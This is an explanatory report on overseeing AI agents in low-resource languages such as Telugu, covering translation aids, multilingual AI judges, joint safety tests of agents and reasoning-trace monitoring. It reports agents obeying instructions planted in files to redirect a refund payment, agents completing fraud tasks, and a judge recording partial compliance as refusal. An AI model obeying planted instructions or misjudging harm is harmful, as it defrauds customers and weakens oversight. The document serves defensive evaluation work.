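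Twelve analysts saw one neural translation and fourteen saw two, from different systems. For half their tasks, they also saw output from an older rule-based system. This output reads badly, but every English word in it comes from a particular Persian word, and where a word is ambiguous, the system prints the alternatives, such as "who/when".

With a single neural translation, analysts correctly identified a comment's subject almost 80% of the time and its stance 70.5% of the time. They judged relevance more accurately when they had extra translations. The table applies the measured effects to an analyst who would be right 75% of the time with one neural translation.

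| Translations shown | Correct relevance judgments |
|---|---|
| One neural | 75% |
| One neural and one rule-based | 82% |
| Two neural | 87% |
| Two neural and one rule-based | 84% |

The rule-based output also helped analysts identify whom a comment was about, probably because it picks out names well. Neither addition reliably improved judgments of stance. Martindale and Carpuat therefore recommend showing two translations for sorting, but advise against relying on them for anything that needs deeper understanding unless someone who knows the language checks the result.

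In the refund case, the reviewer could probably tell from translations that the repairer's report mentions a bank account. Whether the customer agreed to a payment into that account is more like a question of stance, and a second translation may not be enough to answer it.

A second translation can still reveal a line that the first one left out, which a second English-only reviewer can't do. This works best if the translation systems learned from different data, since systems with similar training may make the same mistake. The researchers chose comments so that some translations would be bad, so the accuracy figures don't show how well analysts usually do. They also point out that comparing two versions of a long text could take more effort than it is worth. A full trajectory would be even longer and contain code and tool names, which translation can garble.

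### Aids tested on people who could read the original

Zouhar and colleagues distinguish inbound translation, in which someone reads a translation of another person's text, from outbound translation, in which someone writes in their own language and can't read the result. Overseers mostly deal with inbound translation, but most experiments on translation aids concern outbound translation, and many of the aids overseers might use have been tested only on that.

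The broadest comparison is by Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*. They asked 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish whether Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance were safe to share with a neighbour. Half of the 20 translations were safe, and the other half needed checking by someone bilingual. Participants decided once without help and then again with one of four aids:

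- Error highlights marked suspicious words in the Spanish.
- A language model wrote a short explanation in English of how good the translation was.
- Backtranslation turned the Spanish back into English, so that participants could compare it with the original.
- A question-and-answer table listed two or three questions about the original, each answered once from the original and once from the backtranslation. Colours showed whether the two answers matched.

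| Aid | Correct decisions | Changed from right to wrong | Wrong and not corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question-and-answer table | 76.5% | 7.8% | 15.3% |
| Backtranslation | 71.6% | 7.2% | 21.1% |
| Explanation | 69.3% | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| Error highlights | 64.7% | 10.0% | 25.6% |

All the aids except highlights significantly improved decisions. The difference between the question-and-answer table and backtranslation could be due to chance. Participants abandoned correct decisions most often when given explanations, yet they rated explanations as helpful as the table. Participants in every group except the one given explanations were significantly better at confirming good translations than at catching bad ones, which is a serious weakness for oversight because catching bad translations matters more.

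Mehandru and colleagues found a related problem with 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. The physicians decided whether to give patients Google Translate's Chinese versions of 28 sentences from discharge instructions. They did this first without help, then with either a backtranslation or quality estimation, an automatic prediction of how good a translation is. The researchers scored each physician by

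$$\text{CWA} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} r_s\,\frac{c_s}{5}$$

where $S$ is the number of sentences, $r_s$ is 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, and $c_s$ is the physician's confidence from 1 to 5. A confident mistake therefore costs more than a hesitant one. Multiplied by 100, the average score rose from 11.2 to 19.6 with quality estimation. With backtranslation it hardly moved, from 7.9 to 8.6.

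For the most harmful errors, however, backtranslation was much better than quality estimation. When a sentence about surgeons draining a patient's knee was mistranslated, 91% of physicians with a backtranslation made the right decision, compared with 37% of those with quality estimation. For a mistranslated sentence about two antibiotics, the figures were 94% and 53%. Quality estimation had the higher overall score because it helped physicians accept good translations. An overseer who cares more about missing harm than about extra checks should give more weight to the results on harmful errors. The physicians had more confidence in quality estimation.

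Zouhar and colleagues got a less favourable result for backtranslation. They had 52 English speakers use machine translation to enter customers' questions and requests into web forms in Czech or Estonian, rewording the English when they thought it would help. Native speakers then rated the translations. Participants were about 0.6 points more confident on a five-point scale when they could see a backtranslation, but their translations were not significantly better. Their confidence correlated only weakly with translation quality, at 0.14.

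These findings are easier to reconcile if backtranslation helps people notice errors but not fix them. The physicians and Ki's participants only had to accept or reject a translation, while Zouhar's had to produce a good one. Backtranslation can also introduce an error that makes a good translation look bad, or restore the intended meaning and so hide an error in the translation.

### Which aids survive the reversal

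A reviewer who reads only English can read the translation but not the Telugu original. Ki and colleagues acknowledge that their aids would need changes for such reviewers, and that nobody had yet tested them for this use. The table combines their suggestions with the results of the analyst study.

| Aid | Can the reviewer still use it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Backtranslation | No, because it produces more Telugu | Cannot restore what the English lacks |
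| Question-and-answer table | Yes, after a redesign | Untested in this direction |
| Error highlights | Yes, on the English text | Cannot mark a missing sentence |
| Explanation in English | Yes | May persuade people wrongly |
| Quality estimate | Yes, unchanged | May miss a small but harmful error |
| Second translation | Yes | Little help with stance |

Backtranslation does not serve its purpose when reviewers cannot read the original, because they cannot compare the result with it. They could have a Telugu transcript translated into English, back into Telugu and into English again, then compare the two English versions. But if the first translation dropped a line, both versions would lack it. The two might still match perfectly, which would falsely reassure the reviewers.

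Question-and-answer checks could work if at least one set of answers came straight from the Telugu. For example, a model that reads Telugu could answer "Who should receive the money?" from the repairer's report, and the reviewer could compare the answer with the English translation. The questions would have to come from a fixed list or from the original, because questions that a model wrote from a translation that left out the bank account would be unlikely to cover it. The check would also depend on how well the model reads Telugu.

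Error highlights might help overseers more than they helped the participants in Ki's experiment, who complained that the marks were on Spanish words they couldn't read. An overseer would see marks on English words. But the software also has to mark the right words, and Martindale and Carpuat report that the best systems in a 2023 competition had F1 scores below 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Current language models may be better at this, but a translation without highlights could still be missing part of the original.

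Researchers have also tried highlighting key words and adding notes on emotion or cultural context. *Beyond General Purpose Machine Translation*, a 2022 paper, points out that these aids may just make people trust translations more, including wrong ones. The museum experiment suggests judging any such aid by whether it gives the reviewer something to do when a translation seems doubtful.

Backtranslation becomes useful again if the reviewer writes to the customer, because this is outbound translation. The reviewer can translate "Did you ask us to pay the repairer?" into Telugu and back, and check that the meaning hasn't changed. The reply will need translating too, but a short answer to a direct question leaves less room for error than a long conversation. The retailer would have to hold the payment until the answer arrived.

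### Quality estimation in low-resource languages

Quality estimation is attractive for oversight because it needs neither a correct translation to compare against nor a person who knows the language. A model trained on past ratings or edits takes the original and the translation and predicts how a human judge would rate the translation, or how much editing it would need. A retailer could use the scores to decide which Telugu conversations to send to a Telugu reader and which to leave with the English-only team.

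But the scores reflect general quality, and a harmful error may involve only one word. In the physicians' study, the researchers used the scores to label each translation as keeping all, most or only some of the meaning. Bilingual physicians had judged that nine of the translations carried at least a moderate risk of harm. Quality estimation gave two of these the best label, five the middle one and two the worst, so a rule that sent only translations with the worst label for review would have missed seven of the nine.

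Predicting which individual words are wrong is even harder. The estimator in Zouhar's experiment had an F1 score for wrong words of 0.37 in Estonian and 0.32 with a weaker Czech translation system, but only 0.14 with the strongest Czech one. This is partly because a good system makes few errors, so the estimator has fewer examples to learn from and more correct words to flag by mistake. The estimator also relied mainly on the probability the translation system assigned to each word, which the researchers said could not reliably reveal wrong numbers or names.

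In low-resource languages, it is often unclear whether the scores reflect translation quality. Alastruey and colleagues built an estimator, BLASER 3, that accepts originals in more than 1,600 languages, and it agreed with human ratings better than earlier estimators did. But their collection of human ratings covers 161 language directions, such as Hausa to English, so for most of the 1,600 languages it can't be used to check whether a high score goes with a good translation.

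Adjovi and colleagues found a way such scores can fail when they examined BERTScore, which converts a translation and a correct version into lists of numbers and compares them. In both Hausa and Fongbe, different sentences in the same language had a similarity above 0.99, so a bad translation could score almost as well as a good one. BERTScore needs a correct translation, so it isn't quality estimation, but many quality estimators are built on similar language models. If such a model represents nearly all Hausa sentences alike, it can't identify which one an English sentence translates.

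As with filters, someone who knows the language has to help set cut-offs for the scores. In the physicians' study, scores could range from −1 to 1, but the best label began at 0.101 and the worst ended at 0.072, a gap of only 0.029. The researchers chose these cut-offs after one bilingual physician had judged 125 sentences from similar medical conversations. A retailer could pay a Telugu speaker to judge a sample of its customers' messages in the same way, which would take far less time than reading every conversation.

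## AI judges that read the language directly

The retailer could give its Telugu conversations to a language model that reads Telugu and ask whether the agent behaved properly, instead of translating them for its English-only reviewers. A model used this way is an AI judge. It might notice the line about the bank account even where a translation system would have dropped it, and it could read every conversation, while a human Telugu reader could read only a sample. But the English-only reviewers couldn't check its verdicts. Meta claims that its AI review makes fewer mistakes than people, but that claim is about the average over all languages, so it doesn't show how well a judge works in Telugu.

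### What a judge sees and what it returns

The instructions for a judge usually have three parts, which *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) describes as a role, a rubric and an output format. The role states what the model is evaluating and in which language. The rubric lists the criteria, and the output format sets the form of the verdict, such as "correct" or "incorrect", or a grade from 1 to 5, often with a sentence of explanation. The text under review comes after the instructions, and is a question and an answer for a chat system or the whole trajectory for an agent. If the conversation is in Telugu, for example, the operator can keep the instructions in English or translate them too.

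A rubric works better when it asks about facts. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, reports a June 2026 test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea. Three agents carried out 12 routine tasks, such as handling a refund, and the judge answered 5 to 15 yes/no questions about each task. One criterion was that no email disclosed an API key (a password for software), because "no sensitive information" would have left the judge to decide what counts as sensitive. The judge could also answer "not applicable", so an agent that never sent the email got no credit for keeping secrets out of it.

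In the refund case, a judge could answer "Did the money go to an account in the customer's name?" from the names and numbers alone, but it would need to understand Telugu to answer "Did the customer ask for the repairer to be paid?" If the retailer asks these questions separately, it can see which verdicts depend on the judge's understanding of Telugu.

The Singapore–Korea test showed how much a result can depend on the test setup, though it did not compare languages. Each institute built its own version of the tools and ran the same agents, with the same model as judge. On Singapore's six tasks, one agent met every correctness criterion in 58% of runs with Singapore's version and 35% with Korea's.

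### Discrepancy rate and kappa

The discrepancy rate is the share of cases on which a judge and a human annotator give different verdicts. If they agree on 77% of cases, it is 23%. Some of that agreement would happen by luck, and a statistic called kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Suppose that the judge and the annotator each pass 40% of cases and fail 60%. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would both pass 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 of the cases and both fail 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so chance agreement is 0.52. Then

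$$\kappa = \frac{0.77 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} = 0.52$$

(It is a coincidence that kappa equals chance agreement here.)

A much worse judge can have the same discrepancy rate. If the judge and the human raters each pass only 14% of cases, chance agreement rises to about 0.76, and 77% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.05. A judge that marked every case as a fail without reading it would have a discrepancy rate of only 14%. In the Telugu test described below, people did pass only roughly 14% of one agent's runs.

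Both measures also treat all disagreements alike, so an operator needs the judge's recall and false-positive rate as well.

### Chat answers in ten languages

The largest comparisons of AI judges with people come from two joint exercises by an international network of AI safety institutes and similar offices, with participants from eight countries and the European Union. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the earlier one, from February 2025. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people with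 native fluency then did the same.

The annotators accepted 85.1% of one model's answers on average and 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages were within about 10 to 15% of those in English, and protection against jailbreaking was the weakest.

The judge disagreed with people most often in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%), followed by Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). In the other four languages, including Kiswahili, the rate was 5% or less. These rates look low partly because most answers were acceptable. A judge that accepted everything would have disagreed with people on about 21% of answers.

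The judge and the annotator disagreed most often about answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway. In one case, a user who had a lock of a named man's hair asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what the test would need and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted this as factual and suitably cautious, while the annotator thought the detail encouraged the user to go ahead. Such disagreements also occurred in English, so better language skills alone would not prevent them.

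The right verdict can also depend on the country. The Cantonese annotators worked in Canada, and one prompt meant to test copyright violations involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which is out of copyright there. An AI judge can't determine from the language alone which country's law applies.

### Agents in nine languages

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the network's later test of agents. This test used the same languages as the earlier one, except that Hindi replaced Cantonese and Malay. Each language had 156 tasks about fraud or leaks of sensitive information. In 93, the user openly asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In 38, the user's request was honest but a file or web page contained a planted instruction, as in the refund case. The remaining 25 were honest requests that an agent could easily handle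 unsafely, for example by posting a file that contained a password.

The report identifies the models only by letter. Agent A and judge C were large closed models. Agent B and judge D were smaller open-weight models, and judge D's developer supported only English. An agent passed if it refused a harmful request, ignored a planted instruction, or responded to an honest task by completing it safely or asking for clarification.

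Agent A passed 46% of tasks on average (33% to 57% across languages), and agent B passed 23% (14% to 35%). According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, judge C disagreed with people on about 23% of runs on average (15% to 36% across languages), and judge D on about 28% (23% to 41%). Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

The table draws on the sections that national teams wrote about their languages. Where a team gave separate discrepancy rates for fraud and leaks, the table shows their average. The last column shows how often people would have disagreed with a judge that failed every run without reading it, which equals the average pass rate of the two agents.

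| Language | Agent A passed | Agent B passed | Judge C disagreed | Judge D disagreed | Failing every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 57% | 24% | 16% | 25% | 41% |
| French | 51% | 35% | 15% | 24% | 43% |
| Korean | 40% | 20% | 17% | 22% | 30% |
| Farsi | 47% | 21% | 22% | 27% | 34% |
| Hindi | 48% | 26% | 26% | 48% | 37% |
| Kiswahili | 51% | 20% | 38% | 42% | 35% |
| Telugu | about 32% | about 14% | 35–40% | 35–40% | about 23% |

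In the first four languages, both judges did clearly better than simply failing every run. In Kiswahili they did slightly worse, and in Telugu much worse. The comparison is rough because the judges' rates exclude runs that annotators could not classify. Excluding those runs from the last column too would raise it a little. The Telugu verdicts may still contain some information, but a retailer could not use them to decide which conversations are safe to leave unread.

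The order of the worst languages is less certain. Judge D's figure for Hindi exceeds the main results' maximum of 41%, and the Australian team reported rates for Mandarin of 34% to 65%, depending on the judge and the type of risk. That team attributed part of the difference between fraud and leaks to runs that annotators could not classify. The main calculation excluded such runs, so the teams may have counted differently.

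Judge D was 9 points worse than judge C even in English, the only language it officially supported, so language explains only part of its weakness. The Farsi team measured the effect of language more directly by counting cases where people gave the English and Farsi runs the same verdict but the judge gave them different ones. This happened in 5% of cases for judge C and 15% for judge D. Most of judge C's errors in Farsi therefore probably came from cases it would also have misjudged in English.

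In one example, a task told the AI agent to pose as a sales agent and give a customer a phone code that would make a payment. Both AI agents did so in English and in Telugu. Judge D failed the behaviour in English but passed it in Telugu.

### Lenient about some harms, strict about others

In most languages the judges were more lenient than the human annotators, though both judges were stricter in Mandarin. One reason for the leniency was that they sometimes misunderstood what the user wanted, as when they classed a request to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one as harmless. Another was that some judges passed agents that began a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question, because the harm was incomplete. Annotators failed these agents for partly complying. One judge noted that an agent had started the task but still recorded an "outright refusal".

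Although judging was lenient overall, it varied widely by type of task. The Japanese team found that on openly harmful requests in Japanese, one judge passed 58% of agent A's runs, while the team's annotators passed 44%. On honest requests with a planted instruction, the judge passed only 29% and the annotators passed 58%. The English results showed the same pattern, with a larger gap on planted instructions. A judge like this would be more likely to raise a false alarm about an honest refund than to miss a real theft. That is the safer error, but it could fill the review queue. The Farsi team, however, found that judge C disagreed with people on only 4% of runs with planted instructions. The two teams may have labelled the models differently, so the difference could come from the judges, the languages or both.

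The judges had to work out which of the three kinds of task they were looking at. The French team tried a rubric without this step, because the testers already knew the answer. An operator can't skip it, because it doesn't know in advance which customers are honest or which files contain planted instructions.

Good results on chat answers may not carry over to agents. In Kiswahili, the discrepancy rate was at most 5% in the chat exercise and around 40% in the agent exercise. The two exercises used different models and tasks, and agent trajectories are longer and harder to assess than chat answers. After feedback from the earlier round, the institutes also kept the judges' verdicts off the main annotation sheet in the agent exercise to avoid influencing annotators. Some of the agreement in the chat exercise may therefore have come from annotators seeing the judge's verdict first.

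### When the tools are translated too

Translating the requests isn't enough to test an agent in Telugu, because the agent also reads and writes data through its tools, which are pieces of code. The institutes had to decide which parts of about 130 tools to translate, and they agreed to follow what programmers in each language normally do. The Farsi, Hindi and Telugu teams left the names of tools and variables in English and translated most of the text that passed through them, such as messages and people's names.

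This caused errors unrelated to safety. A name in the request has to match the name in the tool's data exactly. The Telugu team wrote names in Telugu script in both places, but the agents sometimes converted them to Latin letters before searching, and the search found nothing. One agent failed a Hindi task in the same way, while the other kept the names in Hindi script and succeeded. A retailer would have this problem whenever customers write their names in one script and its database stores them in another.

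Such failures left many harmful tasks half done. In the Telugu fraud tasks, 36% of agent A's runs and 22% of agent B's ended with the harmful act partly carried out, compared with 14% and 6% in English. The Farsi team saw a similar pattern and concluded that the agents were less able to do harm in Farsi, not more careful. It expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved. The judges tended to misread half-finished harm, so these failures may also explain some of the high discrepancy rate in Telugu. If so, the rate could fall as agents get better at finishing tasks, even if the judges don't improve.

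Other limits make small differences in these results unreliable. The institutes ran each agent only once per language, and a gap of 2 percentage points is about three tasks. Each language also had few annotators. In Telugu, for example, one person labelled the runs and a second reviewed the labels. Annotators sometimes disagreed about whether a run was harmful, such as when an agent sent personal data to a doctor, so the discrepancy rate reflects differences in human judgement as well as the judge's errors.

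### The same correct answer in different languages

Fu and Liu tested a narrower point, whether a judge gives the same verdict when only the language changes. They took correct answers that existed in several languages, such as the solution to a maths problem, and asked five models whether each was correct. The tests covered 25 languages. They measured agreement between languages with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, treating a judge's verdicts in each language as those of a separate rater. The average was around 0.3.

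This sounds worse than it is. Every answer was correct, so a good judge would nearly always say "correct", and chance agreement would be very high. On questions about a short text, GPT-3.5 gave the right verdict 97.7% of the time, yet its Fleiss' kappa was only 0.14. Chance agreement there was 0.977² + 0.023² ≈ 0.955. Working backwards through the formula, the observed agreement was

$$0.955 + 0.14 \times (1 - 0.955) \approx 0.96$$

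The model therefore gave the same verdict in any two languages about 96% of the time. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) reports the same drop in kappa when scores are skewed and describes it as an artefact of the statistic.

The inconsistency was more serious in maths. GPT-4o was right 85% of the time with a kappa of 0.24, which implies that it gave the same verdict in two languages about 80% of the time. Llama 3.3's verdicts on Telugu maths answers agreed with its English verdicts barely more often than chance (kappa 0.002). Larger models were not reliably more consistent, and neither was Aya Expanse, a model trained for multilingual use. Yes/no verdicts were usually more consistent than grades, which supports the use of yes/no questions in the Singapore–Korea test. Because the study included no wrong answers, it can't show how many a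 judge would catch, which is what an overseer most needs to know.

### How far newer models may have closed the gap

The judges in all these studies are now old. Fu and Liu tested models from 2024 or earlier, and the newest of the four models Mehrabi and colleagues tested was Gemma 3, from early 2025. Current models are much better at long tasks and may also be much better judges, but these studies can't show how much better.

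One indirect sign of progress is that annotators in the phone-task comparison by Caciolai and colleagues mostly agreed with an AI system about why runs had failed. But explaining failures that a checker has already found is easier than finding them, and the study did not include Telugu.

Researchers often use AI judges without checking them in the language being judged. The survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined 33 papers that used AI judges in multilingual or low-resource settings. In 23 of them, researchers compared the judge with human judgments or known correct labels in at least one language, but sometimes only in English. One team, for example, built a judge of dialogue in five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English. Eight papers reported no check of the judge, and three of these involved low-resource languages. OpenAI's GPT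 models served as judges in 26 of the 33 papers and were the only judges in 10.

In July, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, published *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). It advises developers to validate AI judges separately for each language and cultural context before relying on them, and to report results by language and, where relevant, by dialect or script. The advice concerns tests for weapons and cyberattack risks, but it applies equally well to a refund agent. The retailer could follow it by comparing its judge's verdicts with those of Telugu readers on a sample of its own conversations.

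### Instructions in the customer's language

If a judge misreads Telugu, instructions in Telugu might help. Mehrabi and colleagues tested instructions in the language of the text as one of nine ways of prompting four open-weight judges in 27 languages, though Telugu was not among them. In most of the comparisons, the judges graded human-written texts from 1 to 5, so a change in the grade reflected the judge and not the quality of the text.

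Translating the instructions raised Gemma 3's average grade by 0.83 points and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32. In Yoruba, Aya's grade fell by 2.16 points. The effect on accuracy also depended on the judge. On human-rated translations involving African languages, the correlation between Gemma's grades and the human ratings rose from 0.41 with English instructions to 0.46 with translated ones, while Aya's fell from 0.33 to 0.22. Native speakers had checked the translated instructions in only some of the languages, so bad translations may have caused part of the decline. An operator has to test translated instructions on the judge it plans to use, because they can help one model and harm another.

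In the published comparison, average agreement with people was lowest, at 0.32, when the judge translated a text into English before grading it. This is weaker evidence against translation than it appears, because much of the task was to grade translations, and translating them again can hide the errors the judge should find. This is less of a problem when the text isn't itself a translation, such as a conversation about a refund.

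Assigning the judge a suitable expert role worked best, with an average correlation of 0.48 with human ratings. The ratings used for this average covered only translations and English summaries, so the study doesn't show whether the same role would help a judge assess an agent's actions.

### Several judges, and people for the doubtful cases

Another remedy is to take a majority vote among several judges. Fu and Liu tried this with Llama, Qwen and Aya. The vote was more consistent across languages than the worst of the three judges in most of their tests, but more consistent than the best one in only 2 of 10 settings. They recommend voting for operators who don't know which judge is best. An operator that can find out which judge works best in Telugu may be better off using that one.

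Voting helps most when judges make different mistakes. Suppose that each of three judges catches 800 of 1,000 harmful runs (these numbers are invented). If their misses are independent, a majority catches

$$1000 \times (0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2) = 896$$

Suppose that 150 of the runs depend on a Telugu idiom that none of the judges understands. Each judge still catches 800 runs, but a majority vote catches only about 842. Flagging a run whenever any judge objects would still miss the 150. When each judge catches fewer than half of the harmful runs, a majority vote lowers recall. Three independent judges that each catch 40% would catch only 35% by majority vote.

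Vij and colleagues suggest automatically flagging borderline cases for people to review. Disagreement between judges is one way to find them. If two of the judges in the example made independent mistakes, sending every split verdict to a Telugu reader would leave only 40 harmful runs that both judges had passed. With the idiom that both misunderstand, it would leave about 153. The Telugu reader would see the cases that at least one model had understood, while those that neither understood would pass as safe. A retailer that sends split verdicts to a person therefore also needs to send some unanimous ones.

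A judge's uncertainty could also signal which texts a person should review, but the bias towards leniency makes it risky to rely on. The survey describes a study in which GPT-4 tended to give higher scores when people disagreed about a text, especially in lower-resource languages and non-Latin scripts. A person should have reviewed those texts, but GPT-4's scores would have made them look fine.

A different kind of checker may add more than another judge of the same kind. The Canadian team tried Granite Guardian, a small filter, on the Telugu prompts from the agent exercise. It flagged 99% of the fraud prompts and 96.5% of the leak prompts as harmful. The second figure matches 28 of the 29 openly malicious leak requests, so the team probably tested only those. In that case, it measures recall but not how often the filter wrongly flags honest requests like the one from the customer in Hyderabad.

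### Mistakes that judges and agents have in common

Judges and agents are both language models, often trained on similar text, so a judge may miss a harm for the same reason the agent caused it. The Telugu phone-code case fits this pattern, since both agents and one judge treated the request as acceptable. In Kiswahili fraud tasks, both judges disagreed with people about twice as often on agent B as on agent A, which the Kenyan team attributed to agent B's incomplete and ambiguous responses. Two judges that have difficulty with the same runs are less independent than an operator would want.

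The averages by language show a less consistent connection. Telugu had the least safe agents and some of the least accurate judges. But in Korean the agents did badly and the judges did well, and in Kiswahili agent A did fairly well and both judges did badly. Being safe in a language and judging safety in it seem to be partly separate abilities. A direct test would compare, in each language, how often a judge misses harm by an agent built on the same model as the judge and by an agent built on a different one.

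The survey cites research on one kind of shared bias, showing that models tend to overrate text they generated themselves. It adds that this is a particular concern for languages that few models support, because an operator may have little choice but to use the same model as agent and judge. A retailer might find, for example, that the model running its Telugu customer service is also the one that reads Telugu best.

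The planted instruction in the refund case could also mislead the judge, because it is addressed to any AI system that opens the file, and the judge has to open the file to do its work. The Frontier Model Forum warns that screening designed for English can overlook instructions in other languages inside documents that an agent reads. A judge that obeyed the instruction might record the payment as authorised. The retailer can reduce this risk by giving one judge the conversation and the tool calls without the attachment, and asking only whether the customer agreed to pay the repairer. That judge would not see the repairer's instruction, and the customer's own message contains no such agreement.

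## Reading a model's reasoning and internal activity

An overseer might avoid depending on translation systems and AI judges, which both have to interpret the customer's Telugu, by monitoring the agent's reasoning and internal activity. The agent's reasoning trace is often in English even when the customer writes in Telugu. A small classifier called a probe can also check the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, for signs of deception or a harmful request.

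### What a trace can reveal

Developers want to read traces because traces can show why an agent acted. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, explain why this often works. A current language model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of computation before it writes the next word. A longer chain of steps has to pass through the words it has already written. On hard tasks, the trace therefore serves as the model's working memory, and some of the reasoning has to appear there. On easier tasks, models often write out their reasoning anyway. The paper includes "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to" as an example of what agents write when tricked by a planted instruction. A line like that in the refund case would give an English-only reviewer enough reason to freeze the payment.

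But the trace may leave out what determined the answer. The working-memory argument implies only that some of the reasoning appears in the trace, and other relevant steps can take place in the activations. A refund takes few steps, so the agent could copy the account number from the repairer's report and write only "processing the refund". An innocent-looking trace is therefore weak evidence that all is well, though a suspicious one is good evidence that something is wrong.

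### English reasoning about other languages

*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) compared the languages in which models reasoned and answered. On competition maths problems, GPT-OSS-20B reasoned in English 93 to 100% of the time, depending on the language of the question. The larger GPT-OSS-120B mostly answered in the language of the question but reasoned almost entirely in English. The agents that Mukherjee and colleagues tested in Indian languages also reasoned in English.

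The language a model reasons in can depend on the task. Qwen-3-235B-Thinking reasoned mostly in English about the maths problems, but on a second test it always reasoned in the language of the question. An agent might therefore produce English reasoning traces for some Telugu conversations and Telugu traces for others.

English-only reviewers can read an English trace, but it shows only what the agent took the customer to mean. Son, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought*, found that models reasoning in English about Korean prompts often mistranslated them, especially where the meaning depended on Korean culture. The errors accumulated, and the reasoning drifted off topic as it moved further from the original wording. People who know the user's language but little English are the most likely to notice such mistakes, but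 English traces are harder for them to check.

### Why traces mix languages

Developers train reasoning models partly by giving them problems, checking the final answers with a program, and reinforcing whatever led to correct ones. The program doesn't check the language of the steps in between, so a model loses no reward by switching languages as it reasons. If switching helps it find the right answer, training will encourage it.

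In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) measured how often several versions of a model switched languages when answering 500 maths problems. Qwen2.5-32B, which had only been pre-trained, switched in 14.8% of its responses to the Chinese versions. After further training on human examples and ratings, the rate was 8.8%. In QwQ-32B-Preview, which also had reward training, it was 77.4%. QwQ-32B-Preview switched in only 0.6% of its responses to the English versions, so it seems to default to English for reasoning.

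In a smaller model, language mixing increased during reward training, and mixed-language responses did better than single-language ones. Li and colleagues still call their conclusion about reward training preliminary, because the models they compared also differed in other ways. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, another reward-trained model, switched languages in only 10.9% of its responses to Chinese problems.

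Even in QwQ-32B-Preview, only about 4% of the text in responses to Chinese problems was in another language. Many switches were for a technical term such as "polynomial long division", but the model sometimes switched entirely to English when it got stuck. A reviewer who reads only English would understand scattered terms and perhaps the passages where the model got stuck.

To test whether mixing languages affects accuracy, Li and colleagues blocked QwQ-32B-Preview from writing English words in its responses to Chinese problems. Accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points. On questions from China's college entrance exam, however, the model did better when restricted to Chinese. The researchers then trained a small classifier to predict which language switches would help and used it to control the model's switching. This raised accuracy by 1.6 points on the first set of problems and 2.9 on the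 exam questions, although the gains varied considerably with how they split the data.

These experiments cover maths in two languages with plenty of training text, and blocking words may also harm a model's writing in ways unrelated to the language of its reasoning. The results still give developers a reason to hesitate before forcing traces into one language. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) reports that the makers of Magistral and MAI-Thinking-1 did add a reward for staying in one language. Korbak and colleagues warn that training a model on how its trace looks, including its style, may make the trace a less faithful record of how the model reached its answer. A language reward might have this effect too, though they do not discuss that case.

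### A score for legibility

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (October 2025), Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose having an AI model score each reasoning trace from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage. Legibility is whether the person who wrote the prompt could follow the reasoning without help, and coverage is whether the trace contains all the steps needed to reach the answer.

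A trace written entirely in a different language from the prompt gets 0 for legibility, however clear it is. In one example, the question is in English and the model correctly works out the length of a triangle's side in German. The trace scores 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage.

Emmons and colleagues favor this rule because they assume that the person who wrote the prompt will be the first to check the model's output, and because they think a monitor should flag an unexpected change of language as an anomaly. They acknowledge that the rule may be wrong for translation tasks, or for a model that does most of its reasoning in one language whatever the prompt. A later version could accept any high-resource language.

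The five models tested averaged at least 97% of the maximum legibility score. DeepSeek-R1 occasionally switched to Chinese, but the scoring model detected no foreign languages in the other models' traces. The questions came from tests written mainly in English, so these scores don't show what happens with Telugu prompts. GPT-OSS-120B scored 99.7% but would score close to 0 on the translated maths problems, where it reasoned almost entirely in English.

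The assumption behind the rule does not hold in the refund case, because the customer writes the prompt and someone else checks the trace. The reviewer reads English but not Telugu, yet a clear English trace would score 0 and a clear Telugu trace would score 4. The retailer could fix this by asking whether the trace is in a language its reviewers read.

More important for oversight, Emmons and colleagues score only traces that led to correct answers, so that a model's confusion on hard problems doesn't affect the result. This makes sense for their purpose, but it leaves out runs in which an agent misunderstood the user. They also had the full traces, whereas some developers give customers only a summary.

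### What it costs to fix the language

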